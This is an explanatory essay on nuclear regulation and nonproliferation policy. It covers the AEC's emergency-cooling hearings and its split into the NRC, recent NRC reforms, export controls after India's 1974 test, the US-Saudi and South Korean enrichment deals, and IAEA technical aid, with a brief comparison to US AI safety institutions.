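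The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, it issued "interim acceptance criteria" that cooling systems had to meet. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, every plant then running or awaiting a licence could meet them, but Walker and Wellock write that some utilities would have had to reduce power. The same month, the AEC cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the criteria's limit.

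The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, attacked the criteria, and its members were surprised to find that many Oak Ridge scientists agreed. To keep the issue from delaying one licence after another, the AEC called a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups took part. Ford and Kendall (1974), who did much of the coalition's technical work, noted that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Daniel Ford, whose degree was in economics, questioned witnesses himself, over objections from the board and the industry lawyers that he was not technically qualified.

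The coalition could not subpoena anyone, but the AEC released internal memos after the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Two senior staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned weeks before the criteria came out that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors based on those predictions. Colmar told the hearing that the criteria were "a triumph of hope over reason". Another staff member, Norman Lauben, testified that a system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown if one variable in the programs was off by 20 percent, which was within the uncertainty of measurement. The head of the task force disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood that area better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

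Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and reactor safety research, defended the criteria. Ford asked him whether a heat-transfer formula they relied on described steady conditions or the rapidly changing ones of an accident, and Shaw could not recall ever considering it in those terms. When Cherry asked whether his office censored the Idaho laboratory's reports, Shaw answered yes, in the sense that he kept speculation out of them. The laboratory's safety manager, J. Curtis Haire, testified that the aim was to avoid answering public inquiries. Haire later lost that job, though his employers denied that it was a reprisal. Rosen had already gone to an advisory post. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a sheet of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

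The advisory committee took no part in the hearing. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), its members had asked that the public receive their advice only in written consensus reports. This would have concealed the fact, revealed under cross-examination, that three of the members who knew most about emergency cooling had doubts about the criteria.

The AEC also had arguments on its side. Its staff took the Idaho results into account, each month of delay cost utilities millions of dollars, and most experts thought a severe accident very unlikely. The final rule made only small but important changes to the criteria. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power.

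The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not show who had been right either. The water escaped through a stuck valve rather than a broken pipe, and the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment held. The stronger evidence against the AEC is how its managers treated their own experts. The details of edited reports and lost jobs come from the account that favors the challengers. Walker and Wellock, historians employed by the AEC's successor, do not discuss those details, but they agree that the AEC diverted safety money and held back the Idaho results, and that its experts disagreed about the criteria.

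### The split

The energy crisis finally moved the White House to act. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. The commission's critics wanted a regulator that did not answer to promoters, so both sides could support the same bill for nearly opposite reasons.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), called the AEC's regulatory side "weak and undernourished". Regulation's share of the combined budget for regulating and developing civil reactors rose from 3.8 percent in 1969 to 14 percent by 1974, but the number of plants running, under construction or planned more than doubled, to 247. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division unchanged. The senators gave the new regulatory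 body its own research staff so that it would not depend on the developers for evidence.

They also proposed a separate bureau for nuclear security. An internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because regulators paid more attention to reactor safety. Safety had itself received too little attention because the AEC was also promoting nuclear power.

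President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing the following January, and the promotional work and the weapons programme went to a new research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how both the NRC and the department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. On its blog, the NRC (2014) credited the separation with "ensuring credible oversight" of the industry.

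### What a pure regulator overlooks

Critics now argue that nuclear regulators are too cautious. An official who approves a reactor that later fails will be blamed, but one who delays a sound reactor for five years will hear complaints from almost no one except the applicant, because the people who would have used the electricity never learn what they missed. Because the AEC also promoted nuclear power, it at least employed people whose job was to care about that loss.

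President Trump made this criticism official in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order accuses the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard for the harm such caution does, and of charging applicants by the hour, which rewards slow reviews. It states that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation.

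The contrast is real, but the NRC did not necessarily cause it. Utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978 and cancelled many they had planned. Public support fell after Three Mile Island and again after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In the nine years from August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s.

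Congress had already required the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to work efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Trump's order cites that wording but goes further by making "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the mission. The order also sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, asks the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and calls for lighter security rules where the current ones are unnecessarily burdensome.

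The NRC had 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations. It proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported, and then finalized several narrower changes:

- Since October, companies have been able to support a licence application with data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has tested. The Union of Concerned Scientists, still involved after 55 years, objected, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.
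- A rule of 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC also wrote into the rule its usual practice of leaving nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications out of the documents that the parties must disclose. Internal memos were the challengers' best evidence in 1972.
- A rule of 17 November narrows the work of the advisory committee, whose members had first raised the alarm about core meltdown in the 1960s. It no longer has to review licence renewals, and it loses its regular review of the NRC's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives the expected saving as less than $400,000 a year. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

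NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the committee change "focuses that expertise where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

Even after these changes, the NRC differs from the AEC because it doesn't fund or own reactors, and the Department of Energy still promotes nuclear power. But the NRC now has a duty to help the industry and will rely more on the department's test results. The new rules are only weeks old, so nobody can yet tell whether safety has suffered.

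### Dividing the IAEA

Critics of the IAEA object, as critics of the AEC once did, that one body both promotes nuclear power and oversees it. In CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*, Linda Pentz Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear criticised a 2024 summit in Brussels where the agency promoted nuclear power while its director general, Rafael Grossi, was warning about Iran's enrichment and the reactors in Ukraine's war zone. Gunter argues that civil programmes give countries the technology, materials and trained people for a weapon, so an agency that spreads these programmes defeats its own purpose.

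Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues more narrowly that the agency's conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of new inspection tools. He writes that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA detected a violation only in North Korea. But he gives at least as much weight to two other problems, which a separate inspectorate would inherit. The amount of material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while the number of inspection days barely changed, and governments have not agreed on what to do once inspectors find a violation.

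The comparison with the AEC is also weaker than it looks. The AEC spent a small fraction of its civil reactor money on regulation, while the IAEA spends more of its regular budget on verification than on promotion. AEC managers defended an industry they had helped to create, whereas IAEA inspectors check other governments' nuclear material accounts. Gunter gives no example from the IAEA comparable to Shaw's edited reports.

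Defenders of the present arrangement reply that without promotion many states would not join or pay. They seem right about the money. Developing countries have enough votes to block the budget, and they already complain about how the agency funds aid. Separating promotion from inspection would probably make aid more dependent on donors and give those countries little reason to vote for a bigger inspectorate.

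The reply is only partly convincing on membership. The NPT obliges its non-weapon states to accept safeguards whether or not they receive aid, but it does not oblige them to accept the Additional Protocol. Roberts counts only 115 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements as having the protocol in force in 2012. An inspectorate with no aid to offer would have a harder time persuading the rest. Congress could split the AEC by passing a law, but the IAEA's members would have to agree to be inspected by whatever replaced it. Splitting the IAEA seems unwise unless someone can show that promotion is distorting what inspectors report.

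### The AI institute's new mission

A smaller version of the same issue has come up in AI policy. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on their risks. In June 2025 the department, under President Trump, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But the department also wanted it to be industry's main point of contact in government and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

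The center does not issue licenses, so it cannot approve an unsafe model as the AEC could approve an unsafe reactor. It can still face the pressure Haire described, because a test result that embarrasses an American developer may also help the foreign regulators the center is supposed to resist.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that nobody can check modern AI systems against regulations the way engineers check older technologies, because the systems' behavior emerges from training rather than design. They still think governments should keep at least part of the expert-agency model, which they consider successful in aviation and nuclear power. They expect effective AI governance to need consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosure of training data and the capacity to intervene quickly.

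The cooling hearings complicate both halves of this argument. In 1971 nobody could say how a large reactor core would behave in a loss-of-coolant accident either, and the AEC licensed plants using simulations that its own experiments had called into question. AI is probably the harder case, because nuclear regulators could build bigger experiments and the physics was well understood, but the difference is one of degree. The AEC also already had consolidated authority, along with the licences, the laboratories and most of the country's experts. Those experts' doubts became public because outsiders had the right to demand a hearing and question officials there.

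## India's 1974 test and the control of nuclear exports

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear energy abroad as well as at home, and it sold heavy water for a research reactor that Canada was building in India. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the first country to explode an atomic bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use. Over the next two decades, the governments that sold nuclear technology tightened their conditions of sale. The United States had pushed hardest for those conditions, but since 2008 it has led in making exceptions to them.

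### A reactor for peaceful purposes

Canada gave India the reactor as foreign aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth scheme for developing countries in Asia. Under the *Agreement on the Canada-India Colombo Plan Atomic Reactor Project* (1956), Canada paid the costs incurred outside India and trained Indian staff, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. CCNR (1996), a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, puts the total cost at about $17 million and Canada's share at $9.5 million. The reactor started up in July 1960. Its name, CIRUS, combined the initials of Canada and India with "US" for the American heavy water.

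Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so CIRUS, like Canada's CANDU reactors, could run without enriched fuel. This suited India, which had no enrichment plant. But the same property lets such a reactor produce plutonium efficiently, and Homi Bhabha wanted plutonium for India's power programme. In the 1960s India built a reprocessing plant at the same site, Trombay, near Bombay, and foreign inspectors had no right to enter it.

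Canada's agreement with India limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The American contract of 16 March 1960, quoted in a State Department (1970) telegram, allowed India to use the heavy water only "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

### Why the promise failed

Neither contract defined "peaceful". Engineers in those years seriously considered digging harbours with nuclear explosions, and the AEC had a programme for it called Plowshare. India could therefore argue that an explosion might be peaceful. The NPT's ban covers every nuclear explosive, but India refused to join, so only its old contracts bound it.

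The suppliers saw the danger years before the test. In late 1970 the State Department warned India that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that using CIRUS plutonium for one would be incompatible with the heavy-water agreement. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) records that Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly. India did not accept the American interpretation. On the day of the test, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable to the American ambassador to India, reviewed Indian officials' public statements. The officials had spoken openly of studying peaceful explosions, and the cable concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

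Canada also had little right to check, because by the time the two governments discussed safeguards in detail, it was too committed to the project to insist on stronger ones. In 1972 its Atomic Energy Control Board judged that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste. By then, Canadian officials had noticed a "blackout" in India's statistics on plutonium production. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, an article on declassified American files, puts India's potential plutonium output at up to 12 kilograms a year, or 1.5 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

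The United States was not watching India's nuclear programme very closely either. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger saw little value in the NPT and were busy with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. In August 1972 American intelligence agencies rated the chances that India had decided to test as "roughly even". A review after the explosion found that the evidence had justified odds of 60-40 that India had decided to test, and that each office had assumed another was responsible for finding out.

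Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India in response to the test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), but the Soviet Union replaced the lost fuel and equipment. The United States was supplying fuel to two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. A policy paper in the NRC's files advised the government to secure India's assurances about Tarapur first and leave the CIRUS question until later.

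The Carnegie Endowment writes that India "cheated", and notes that the country now admits it tested a weapon design. The accusation seems fair for the period after 1970, when India knew exactly what its suppliers thought they had agreed to. But the suppliers had accepted a vague promise, had little means of checking it, and had no plan for what to do if India broke it.

### The suppliers' rules

The exporters closed these gaps one at a time, over about eighteen years.

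Exporters first drew up a list of the equipment that could be sold only under safeguards, which the NPT does not name. A committee of exporters under the Swiss official Claude Zangger had been working on this since 1971, and published its "trigger list" in September 1974. Selling anything on the list, such as a reactor, heavy water or a reprocessing plant, triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards on the item and on the material it produces. The list would have covered both the CIRUS reactor and its heavy water.

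France, a large exporter, had not joined the NPT and took no part in the committee. A British Foreign Office file, *United States Proposal for Common Nuclear Export Policies*, records that a Canadian official was pessimistic about the committee's future. Canada's view of a proposed new suppliers' club depended on whether France joined, because otherwise a French firm could take any sale that Canada refused.

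France did join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. It began in 1975, when seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, started meeting in London. The IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978. A buyer must promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, peaceful or otherwise, and must protect them against theft. If the buyer copies an enrichment or reprocessing plant, safeguards apply to the copy too. The exporters promised only "restraint" in selling such plants. They would encourage foreign partners to share in owning or running a plant, and the buyer of an enrichment plant would need the seller's consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent. They did not agree on a ban, and West Germany had already contracted in 1975 to sell Brazil both kinds of plant.

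Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, shows how hard it was to restrict nuclear exports. Between 1974 and 1978 the United States negotiated with the Shah of Iran over reactors worth about $6.8 billion. American officials suspected that the Shah wanted a bomb, and proposed that several countries should own any Iranian reprocessing plant. The Iranians resented this as foreign control, and Kissinger, who supported the idea in public, privately called it a "fraud". But officials feared that strict terms would lead the Shah to buy from France or West Germany instead. The talks produced a draft that allowed Washington to buy back the used fuel, but the two sides did not reach a binding agreement before the revolution.

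Cleary finds that American pressure works best on governments that consider their relationship with Washington vital and believe that making fuel would endanger it. South Korea, which depended on American troops, gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976. Pakistan lost its French plant in 1978 but was already working on centrifuges.

Congress went further than the suppliers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made "full-scope" safeguards, covering all of a buyer's nuclear material and facilities, a condition of American nuclear exports to non-weapon states. Leventhal (2005) argues in *CIRUS Reactor’s Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the law would not have existed without CIRUS and the discovery of American heavy water in it. The reasoning for full-scope safeguards follows from the Indian case. If safeguards cover only the imported reactor, the buyer can use the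 skills it learned there to run a second plant without inspections. It can also burn imported uranium in the inspected reactor and save its own for the other.

The law also expanded Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets the terms for nuclear cooperation with other countries. Partners must accept permanent safeguards on what they receive and keep it physically secure. They need American consent to enrich or reprocess it, and the United States can demand it back if they detonate a nuclear device.

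The United States struggled to apply the condition alone. When the new law threatened the fuel supply for Tarapur, President Carter approved a shipment in 1980 despite the NRC's refusal, and in 1982 the United States let France take over the supply. The condition became effective only when the other exporters adopted it in Warsaw in April 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme had embarrassed several of them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would then make new nuclear sales to a non-weapon state only if it had safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The rule exempted contracts signed earlier. Russia used this exemption to sell India two reactors, and China later cited it in selling reactors to Pakistan.

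In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group replaced its general call for "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports with criteria. A buyer should have a full-scope safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until it does, it should have suitable safeguards arranged with the IAEA, which can include a regional system like the one Argentina and Brazil share. The group now has 48 members, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

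### A cartel?

Many buyer states objected from the start. They had renounced nuclear weapons partly in return for the access to peaceful technology that Article IV of the NPT promises. Then a handful of exporters met in London without the buyers and added conditions that were not in the treaty. Critics called the group a cartel. India, whose test prompted the new restrictions, was not a party to the treaty, but the restrictions also applied to members that had kept their promises. The exporters also had a commercial interest in the restrictions, because a country that cannot enrich uranium has to keep buying fuel.

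The suppliers reply that the treaty gives a right to develop peaceful technology but does not oblige any government to sell a particular plant. (Whether that right covers enrichment is a separate legal dispute, and Cleary notes that Washington has traditionally neither affirmed nor denied that it does.) Exporters also use conditions on sales to keep their own promise not to help others get the bomb. Fuel is available on the open market, usually for less than a small country would spend to make it. And restraint can cost a seller billions, as the talks with the Shah showed.

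The suppliers have the stronger argument on the full-scope rule. The rule asks NPT members for nothing they have not already accepted, and in 1995 the treaty's members, most of them buyers, endorsed it as a condition for new supply. The buyers' case is stronger on enrichment, because for decades the decision depended on how much the seller trusted or needed the buyer. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of South Korea, an American ally. South Korea runs 26 reactors and still needs American consent to enrich uranium, while Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactor, has just obtained a possible route to enrichment.

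### The exemption for India

India was also the first big exception to the 1992 rule. President George W. Bush wanted a strategic partner in Asia and argued that an agreement would bring orders for American reactors. Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to allow cooperation with India, although it had stayed outside the NPT and had no full-scope safeguards. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India after heavy American lobbying. In return, India separated its civil reactors from its military ones, accepted inspection of the civil reactors and repeated its voluntary moratorium on testing. It also signed an Additional Protocol, which critics consider much weaker than the standard one.

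Supporters could argue that thirty-four years of isolation had not disarmed India, and that inspectors would now see more of its reactors than before. Opponents answered that imported fuel would free more Indian uranium for weapons, which is the problem that full-scope safeguards address. They also worried about the message to countries that had joined the NPT, since India had kept its bombs and still got nuclear trade.

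The commercial argument has proved weak. No American company has sold India a reactor since the deal, as the Arms Control Association (2026) points out. One reason is a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Russia has sold India more reactors, and Canada resumed uranium sales to India in 2015.

### The gold standard

In 2009, a year after the Indian exemption, the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms any American partner had agreed to. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States, and American officials began to speak of a "gold standard", which is usually defined to include the Additional Protocol as well. The Emirates wanted power reactors quickly and could buy fuel abroad, so it gave up little that it needed. South Korean firms won the reactor contract.

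The Emirates secured a clause that lets it reopen the agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. Few other countries wanted such a standard. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements now in force, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the standard.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi agreement took more than a decade because the kingdom refused to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The Biden administration had also been willing to allow some form of enrichment in return for Saudi recognition of Israel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of session unless both chambers vote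 to stop it and can override a veto.

Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium under the agreement only after the American and Saudi governments study the question together for two years and then agree in writing. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5 percent. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study, and reaching that level takes nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. It is unclear how the operators would keep the technology secret or protect the plant in a war. If the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before pursuing it alone or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report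 cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Two side letters that may settle such points are still secret.

In place of the Additional Protocol, the two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. The Arms Control Association's reading of the text suggests these differences:

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
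| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the extra inspections apply | The country's whole nuclear programme | "Covered sites", where the two countries cooperate |
| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Suspected undeclared sites | Inspectors can request access | No clear right of access; the governments consult the IAEA |

Inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. That would help them notice the misuse of an American-supplied plant, but it would not help them much to find a secret plant elsewhere, which is the problem the Additional Protocol was written to solve.

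The U.S. Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) claims that the deal will expand exports, create jobs and strengthen nonproliferation. Westinghouse, which is Canadian-owned, could sell reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that the kingdom has long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, written during the Biden talks, argued that insisting on the gold standard would itself set back nonproliferation. The United States would presumably have no influence over a programme that another country supplied.

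This is a serious argument for selling reactors without the full gold standard, but a much weaker one for enrichment. Neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in selling enrichment plants to its customers, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright himself said that there was "no reason in the near term" for one in a country without a reactor. The argument also doesn't explain why Washington gave up the Additional Protocol. Wright suggested that only two American partners had accepted it, but Menton replies that only Argentina and Brazil have not, and they have their regional system.

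In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible", which makes all this harder to defend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that the United States would sign nothing that risked proliferation, according to Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). As a senator, he had co-written a bill to require both the Additional Protocol and a Saudi promise not to enrich uranium.

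The deal may also conflict with the 2011 criteria of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the administration does not discuss in its public assessment. American officials could perhaps argue that the bilateral agreement, which the IAEA's board must approve, counts as suitable safeguards. But under the guidelines, such arrangements are a stopgap until the buyer has an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one.

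By early December Congress had not blocked the agreement, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to take effect later in the month. Trump has said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make the agreement harder to carry out.

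### South Korea

South Korea has a better economic case for making its own fuel but has made less progress so far. Its agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission agrees. Washington long opposed this, but changed its position after Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) announced support for "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved nuclear-powered submarines.

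The first talks took place in June 2026. The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reported that Seoul called its enrichment plans "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and accepted that the submarines would need a separate agreement because their use is military. By December the talks had made no further progress. *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) attributes part of the delay to slow South Korean investment in the United States, which suggests that enrichment rights have become part of a trade bargain. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* reported hopes that a mid-December meeting between Lee and Trump would restart the talks, and worries that a Democratic Congress would be harder to persuade.

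Unlike Saudi Arabia, South Korea has an Additional Protocol, a large reactor fleet and plans to use its own technology. But it also has an active public debate about building nuclear weapons, and a plant under its own control would bring it closer to having them than an American-run black box would. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*, Thomas Countryman, who negotiated the existing agreement with Seoul, said the Saudi deal was "the first big reversal of policy" in fifty years and would encourage other countries to do the same for their friends.

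### States that build their own centrifuges

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that export controls can work for much longer, whoever gets an exemption. He argues that they were designed for technologies that were large, expensive and hard to copy, and that the gas centrifuge is none of these. Simple designs date from the 1950s, and small teams in several countries, some without much industry, built working machines with little or no foreign help. A plant of such machines would be too inefficient to compete in the fuel market, but it could supply a weapons programme and would be hard to detect. Kemp concludes that policy must address why states want weapons, since it cannot reliably deny them the means to build them.

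Pakistan built its programme on stolen European designs and imported parts, and Iran and Libya bought from the Pakistani network that grew out of it. These governments took considerable trouble and risk to get foreign technology, which is some evidence against Kemp's claim that centrifuges are easy to develop. But the claim is about what states could do, and past buyers may simply have taken the quicker route. Export controls also helped intelligence agencies, because a state that has to buy restricted parts abroad can reveal its programme. The controls probably slow states down, but how much is hard to say.

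Supporters of the Saudi deal might cite Kemp, since a plant run by Americans looks better than one that Saudi engineers build on their own. But if states can build centrifuges in secret, inspectors need above all the right to look for undeclared sites, so by Kemp's reasoning the Additional Protocol was the condition most worth keeping.

### Competition among sellers

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that the more suppliers compete, the more easily buyers can play them off against each other for better technology and weaker conditions. A cartel that regulates transfers can stop this, so on this view the control that buyers complain about is what makes the system work. The great powers generally want to stop proliferation, but they are best able to do so when one of them dominates and least able when there are several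 in intense rivalry. Gheorghe therefore expected controls to weaken as American dominance faded.

Much of this history fits the warning that if one country refuses a sale, a rival will make it anyway. The Soviet Union replaced Canada as a supplier to India, American officials worried about losing the Shah's business to Europe, and Saudi Arabia invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean bids. The same warning appears in arguments over exports of AI chips.

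Commerce can also favour restraint, though. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, prefers reactor contracts that include fuel for the life of the plant, and would lose that income if its customers made their own. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, adds that sanctions would hurt a country with a civil programme more because it depends on foreign suppliers, and that the programme draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies. Scholars still dispute whether civil aid makes weapons more likely on average. Miller's argument helps explain why the suppliers' conditions have some force after the sale, but they have it only if the suppliers act together when a buyer breaks them, which they did not do in 1974.

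The exemption for India fits poorly with Gheorghe's theory. The United States was still by far the strongest power in 2008, and it used that strength to get the exemption through the suppliers' group. In the Saudi case, too, Washington loosened its terms on enrichment before any rival offered to sell a plant. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, fears that Russia and China will now abandon their restraint and offer enrichment and reprocessing to their partners. If they do, the United States will have set off the competition Gheorghe describes, after doing more than any other country to prevent it.

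## Whether technical aid for civil programmes spreads weapons

Export rules govern what countries sell, but the IAEA also provides free nuclear assistance through its technical cooperation programme, and most of its members receive some every year. The worry behind the trigger list applies to this aid too, because a chemist who learns to handle used reactor fuel on an IAEA fellowship can later use that skill in a weapons programme at home. Political scientists have spent about twenty years testing whether civil assistance spreads weapons, and they still disagree.

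The programme spreads modest sums over many countries. In 2007 it spent more than $93 million in 122 countries and territories, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). About 1,290 projects were running in mid-2008, and each year the agency paid for some 1,600 people to study nuclear subjects abroad. Much of the work does not involve reactors. Hospitals get help with radiotherapy, for example, and water authorities learn to trace groundwater with isotopes. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* puts the median for national projects between 2004 and 2012 at about $347,000 per country per year. That is too little to build an enrichment plant, so if the aid does spread weapons, it must do so mainly through skills, contacts and the occasional sensitive item.

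### How a project gets approved

The IAEA usually approves new technical aid projects every second year, through a process that takes a little over a year. Aloise (2011) described the steps to Congress on behalf of GAO in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Governments send the IAEA their project ideas in September of the year before the vote. Staff screen the ideas that autumn, governments develop them into proposals by March, and the agency's secretariat decides by July which ones to support. Members discuss them around the General Conference in September. In November, a committee of the Board of Governors and then the full Board approve the projects for their entire duration.

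A proposal includes a work plan, a timetable and the amount of help wanted. The government must explain how the project fits its national plans, why nuclear technology is the best way to do the job, and whether it has the necessary safety and security arrangements. Getmansky finds that staff favour projects with strong government backing, and that countries that pay their expected share into the technical cooperation fund get preference. Most recipients sign an agreement promising peaceful use and accepting safeguards on projects where needed, though some have received aid without signing one.

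No formal rule makes a country's eligibility for IAEA technical aid depend on its nonproliferation record. The aid programme's guiding principles forbid political conditions that are not in the agency's Statute, and the official who ran it told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. The IAEA's Safeguards Department separately reviews proposals and running projects for weapons risk, but it keeps the results confidential, even from member governments. When GAO asked how many proposals the department had flagged, the agency declined to say.

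### What the American auditors found

The United States pays about a quarter of the fund and runs its own review, which it set up after an earlier GAO audit in 1997. The State Department leads the review, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories supply the technical judgement. Between 1998 and 2006 the laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals, but they had only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97 percent.

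The reviewers said that a proposal's title is generally not enough to judge the risk, but they still marked 43 proposals as carrying some risk. The IAEA approved 34 of those. The State Department could document what it had done about the laboratories' concerns in only one case.

The audit shows that the programme's largest donor could not tell which projects were dangerous. A reviewer who sees only titles will miss a risky project with a dull name and may flag a harmless one with an alarming name, so 43 is not a reliable count of dangerous projects. The 34 approvals don't prove that the IAEA ignored a danger, since its own safeguards staff may have examined those proposals more fully.

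GAO also objected to who received the aid. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, received $55.7 million between 1997 and 2007. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, received $24.6 million. In 2007, $43.2 million, nearly half of that year's spending, went to states and territories without an Additional Protocol in force.

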